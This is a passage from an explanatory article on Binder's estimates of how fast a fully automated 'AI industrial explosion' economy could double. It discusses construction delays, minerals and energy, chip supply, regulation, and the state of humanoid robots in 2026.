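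Binder did the same calculation for 398 American industries, using government tables for 2017, the most recent available. He included the buildings and equipment each industry needs and how fast they wear out. He then replaced the workers with robots and computers, which the economy also has to make. In his main estimate, a $30,000 robot working nonstop replaces about four full-time workers, and an AI server with eight GPUs replaces more than a hundred. The server figure depends on the human brain's computing power, for which plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000.

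The table converts his growth rates into doubling times. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Today's operating hours | Factories staffed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining costs more and other energy replaces fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Buildings and equipment take time to deliver | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
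| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as in the second row, the economy would double in 1.5 to 2.1 years.

The last row is the least certain, because it depends on how much people choose to consume. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce. In an economy growing this fast, Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output so that they don't fall behind their rivals, and calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months.

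Single industries have grown this fast before. American aircraft production did so during the Second World War, but it drew workers and materials from the rest of the economy. In Binder's calculation, the industries that supply everything else have to double too.

#### Faster methods

Binder considers his estimate cautious because American factories in 2017 used methods that suited expensive human workers. An automated mine would need no offices, driver's cabs or payroll software. Its owners could also buy cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a 30-year lifespan adds little value in an economy that doubles every year. And AI could bring average factories closer to the best ones, though he expects less from this than Davidson and Hadshar do. He cites data in which a factory at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more than the average factory from the same inputs, and assumes that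 AI could close only about a third of that gap.

Old production methods would also help. A 1947 steel mill needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne, which would be an advantage if robots were cheap. With all these changes, Binder's central estimate for the doubling time is four to eight months. He is less confident in this figure, partly because he had to compare goods from different decades, and many have changed too much to be comparable.

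### How delays limit growth

A simple formula shows why the time it takes to build things matters so much:

g = r × exp(−gL)

Here g is the growth rate, r is how much new capital each unit of capital produces in a year, and L is the time in years before new capital can start work. The formula ignores wear. The capital that enters service today comes from work that began L years ago, when the economy was smaller, and exp(−gL) is its size then as a share of its size now. Since g appears on both sides, a computer finds it by trying values until the two sides match. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by g:

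| Delay before capital starts work | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 years | 0.35 years | 0.07 years |
| 1 year | 1.2 years | 0.8 years | 0.4 years |
| 3 years | 2.0 years | 1.5 years | 0.8 years |

Making capital ten times as productive makes growth ten times as fast if there is no construction delay, but only about 2.4 times as fast if the delay is three years. To double every few months, an economy would therefore have to build much faster as well as produce more from each machine.

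Binder's delays are shorter, averaging one month for equipment and six months for buildings. He counts only about half the construction time, because builders buy some materials just before the end. By the same reasoning, a fab that took three years to build would have an average delay of 1.5 years, and at r = 1 the doubling time would be 1.4 years instead of 2.0. But a new fab needs another one to two years to reach full output. Even if buildings took two years to come into use and equipment took six months, Binder's economy would double in about 1.5 years, before allowing for consumption and higher mining costs.

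He leaves out the time customers spend waiting in queues, so most of the six-year wait for an American gas turbine would not count. This makes sense for an economy that has already adjusted to rapid growth, but such queues could be very long in the first few years.

### Minerals and fuel

Nearly all the copper that people have ever mined is still in use. Doubling the world's buildings and machines would take about the same amount again, roughly 800 million tonnes. Miners would have to use poorer ore, so each tonne of copper would take 1.4 times as much mining equipment as it does today. In an economy ten times the present size, it would take 3.3 times as much.

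Binder expects that the equipment needed for dysprosium, the rare earth that keeps magnets working when hot, would rise sevenfold if the economy grew to ten times its current size. Miners would have to dig up large amounts of other rare earths to get enough dysprosium.

These increases have little effect on overall growth, because metal mining is a small part of the economy. Binder estimates that poorer ores would reduce the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. But this estimate covers only geological scarcity. His model has no export controls and treats the economy as a single unit that builds a refinery whenever it needs one.

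Oil would run short much sooner. Binder estimates that about half of the recoverable oil is gone and that 1,500 billion barrels remain. Doubling the world's capital would take 700–1,000 billion barrels, and multiplying it by five would take more than remain. Factories can make oil from coal or gas, but burning those fuels on such a scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

An economy that ran on nuclear power at costs expected for 2030 would double in about 1.4 years, compared with 0.9 years for one that burned fossil fuels. One that ran on solar panels with four hours of battery storage would take 1.5 years. Binder accepted a reader's point that four hours of storage would not last through the night. A reliable solar economy would therefore grow more slowly than that.

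### The first few years

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries to grow this fast. It produces mostly consumer goods and services, whereas Binder's fastest-growing economy devotes about 17% of its output to machinery, compared with 1% today, and nearly 20% to construction, compared with 5% today. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he calculates how quickly the United States could make this change without reducing anyone's consumption.

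Machinery and metals would double within months because they start from a low level. Electricity would take much longer, since it is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital to expand. With factories running around the clock, utility output would double in 2.4 years if new capital could start work at once, and in about four years with realistic delays. The next doubling would take about two more years. If Americans saved 30% of their income and new capital took a year to start work, the first doubling would take 6.7 years. At the 2.1% growth the US government expects for 2026, doubling would take 33 years.

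Binder also calculated how long each industry's capital takes to reproduce itself, counting what it needs indirectly through its suppliers. The whole economy grows more slowly than any of these figures suggest, because every industry needs the others too. With today's fuels, oil and gas extraction is slowest at about six weeks, while machine tools take four weeks. If solar panels supplied all the energy, electricity generation would take 19 months, far longer than any other industry. Although energy is slowest in both cases, making it free would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

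Better technology might change this. Binder sketches a solar grid with very thin panels that last only a year, and estimates that it could double in about ten days to a month. The design depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes in large numbers. The estimate covers only energy, and he thinks robots and chips, with their long supply chains, might be harder to speed up.

### Advanced chips

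Several readers objected that Binder's averages could hide the most difficult industry, leading-edge chipmaking. Binder's data on buildings and equipment cover only about 70 broad industries, so his model treats a fab much like any other electronics factory. The tables also describe American industry, while ASML assembles its EUV machines in the Netherlands and most leading-edge chips come from Taiwan.

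Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could make up for long delays by investing more in chips. In an economy that doubles every year, a company that needs three years to build a fab has to plan for an economy eight times as large. If fabs would otherwise make up 1% of all capital, the economy would have to commit 7–8% of its capital to them. It could probably do that, but the extra fabs would not yet exist when the expansion begins.

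The shortage in the early years would depend on how much computing each robot needs. Binder's model has more than 20 million robots after about four years. At his main estimate of one million billion operations a second per robot, they would need about 670,000 servers drawing 8 gigawatts. ASML's planned 2027 machines could support at most 24 gigawatts of chips a year, so the robots would need a third of a year's output. If each robot needed ten times as much computing, the servers would draw 80 gigawatts, which is more than three years of output, and other AI systems would be competing for the same chips. Both estimates of computing per robot are well within the plausible range for the brain's computing.

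Binder said he had not investigated semiconductors in detail. Another reader suggested that the economy could rely on chips made with older processes, which don't need EUV machines. This might work for the chips inside robots, but the servers that control the robots would use more electricity if they ran on older chips.

### Whether the 2017 methods would scale

An input-output table records averages. Binder assumes that if making $100 of machinery took $30 of metal in 2017, the next $100 will take the same amount, even when the industry is many times larger. In practice, an industry uses its best sites and suppliers first, and it may lack experienced people to set up the new factories. Binder assumes that AI can replace those people immediately.

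Large-scale production also reduces costs, which his calculation leaves out. He repeated the calculation for 18 wealthy countries and found broadly similar growth rates, so the result doesn't depend on something unusual about the United States. But none of those countries has ever expanded all its heavy industry nearly this fast, so the agreement doesn't show that the averages would hold.

### Tasks that robots can't do

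If AI can't do one essential task, that task could limit production. Binder replies, much as Gans and Goldfarb do, that people could move to that task from the automated ones. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, give a formula for the more general case in which one task can partly replace another. If AI does every task except a share f, without limit, and people move to the remaining ones, output grows by a factor of:

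f^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ is again the elasticity of substitution, which has to be below 1. If σ is 0 and people still do one task in 20, the formula gives Binder's factor of 20. If σ is 0.5 and people still do one task in 10, output grows a hundredfold, compared with tenfold if nobody could change jobs.

These gains are enormous, but they depend on people being able to do the remaining work. The formula also assumes unlimited AI labour. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the gain is much smaller if the available chips can do only a few times as much of each automated task as people do now.

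### Regulation and economists' forecasts

Governments could forbid parts of an automated economy or make it wait for permits. Binder thinks this would slow the expansion but not stop it, because the profits would be huge and factories could move to a country that allowed them. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports between the 1780s and the 1840s. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway.

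Regulation could delay a robot economy by years, even without a worldwide ban. Such an economy needs mines, power stations and huge factories, which are harder to hide than blueprints. Authorities can delay these projects, as Texas did with data centres despite the money involved. Moving a factory to another country also takes time, because its owner has to find land, electricity and suppliers there.

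Many economists expect AI to have a small effect for a different reason. Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2024, estimated that AI would add only about 1% to American GDP over a decade. Binder objects that this estimate essentially assumes AI will get no better than it was in 2023. But Acemoglu estimated what automating a limited set of tasks would add, while Binder calculated what would happen if machines did everything, so neither result can show that the other is wrong.

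A forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, similarly argued that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu considered it about as likely as not that widespread automation would lead to growth of more than 30% a year by the end of this century. They also warned against high confidence, because the economic models had never been tested at such growth rates.

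### Robots in 2026

Binder argues that once AI can do all the thinking people do, capable robots would soon follow. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and surgeons also operate with them, so machines can do skilled work when something intelligent controls them. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to take longer than software, because companies already have plenty of records of office work, but collecting data on physical work is very expensive.

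Sales of humanoid robots are growing fast from a very low level. Manufacturers shipped more than 13,000 in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia in Fortune (2026). They shipped over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Only 13% of these went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. More than 60% were for entertainment, research or collecting training data.

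TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a lower total of about 19,100 but reports that over 70% were for industrial and commercial use. "Commercial" may include robots that companies rent out for shows or use to greet customers, which would explain much of the difference.

Humanoid robots in factories are slow. In January 2026, the Chinese manufacturer UBTech acknowledged that its Walker S2 was only 30–50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes and checking quality, according to Infostart's *Csalódást okoztak a humanoid robotok, de tömegével gyártják őket* (2026). UBTech hopes to reach 80% in 2027. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that a person has to change the robot's hands when it switches tasks.

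City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese car-parts factory where about a dozen humanoids load parts into machines. Each part takes them 35–40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker and as little as 10 for a fixed robotic arm. The robots completed just over 60,000 parts in a year, which a single robot running nonstop at that speed could have done in less than a month. The robots succeed more than 98% of the time, but at a 2% failure rate, each would fail about once every half hour of work. According to the article, humanoids will probably need at least eight more years before they can do harder work in car factories, such as welding, painting and assembling wiring.

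Industry could grow rapidly even if robots worked slowly. A robot that did a fifth as much work as Binder assumes and cost $100,000 would still pay for itself in about two years. Tasks that robots can't do at all are a greater problem, because an economy can't copy itself if robots can load parts but can't repair the machines that make those parts.

Robots are getting better at unfamiliar work. The American company Figure says its humanoids completed 56% of trials in 30 homes that were new to them, compared with 9% for a version without the company's data on human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. Figure ran the trials itself, and its robots still need a person nearby because they failed 44% of the time.

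Forecasters expect production to keep growing quickly. TechNode gives projections of 60,000 humanoids for 2026 and 500,000 for 2030, so annual shipments would double about every 16 months. But people still design these robots, build the factories and make most of the parts. Even if every humanoid shipped from 2026 to 2030 could do any physical job, there would be only about a million, far fewer than the 20 million in Binder's model after four years.
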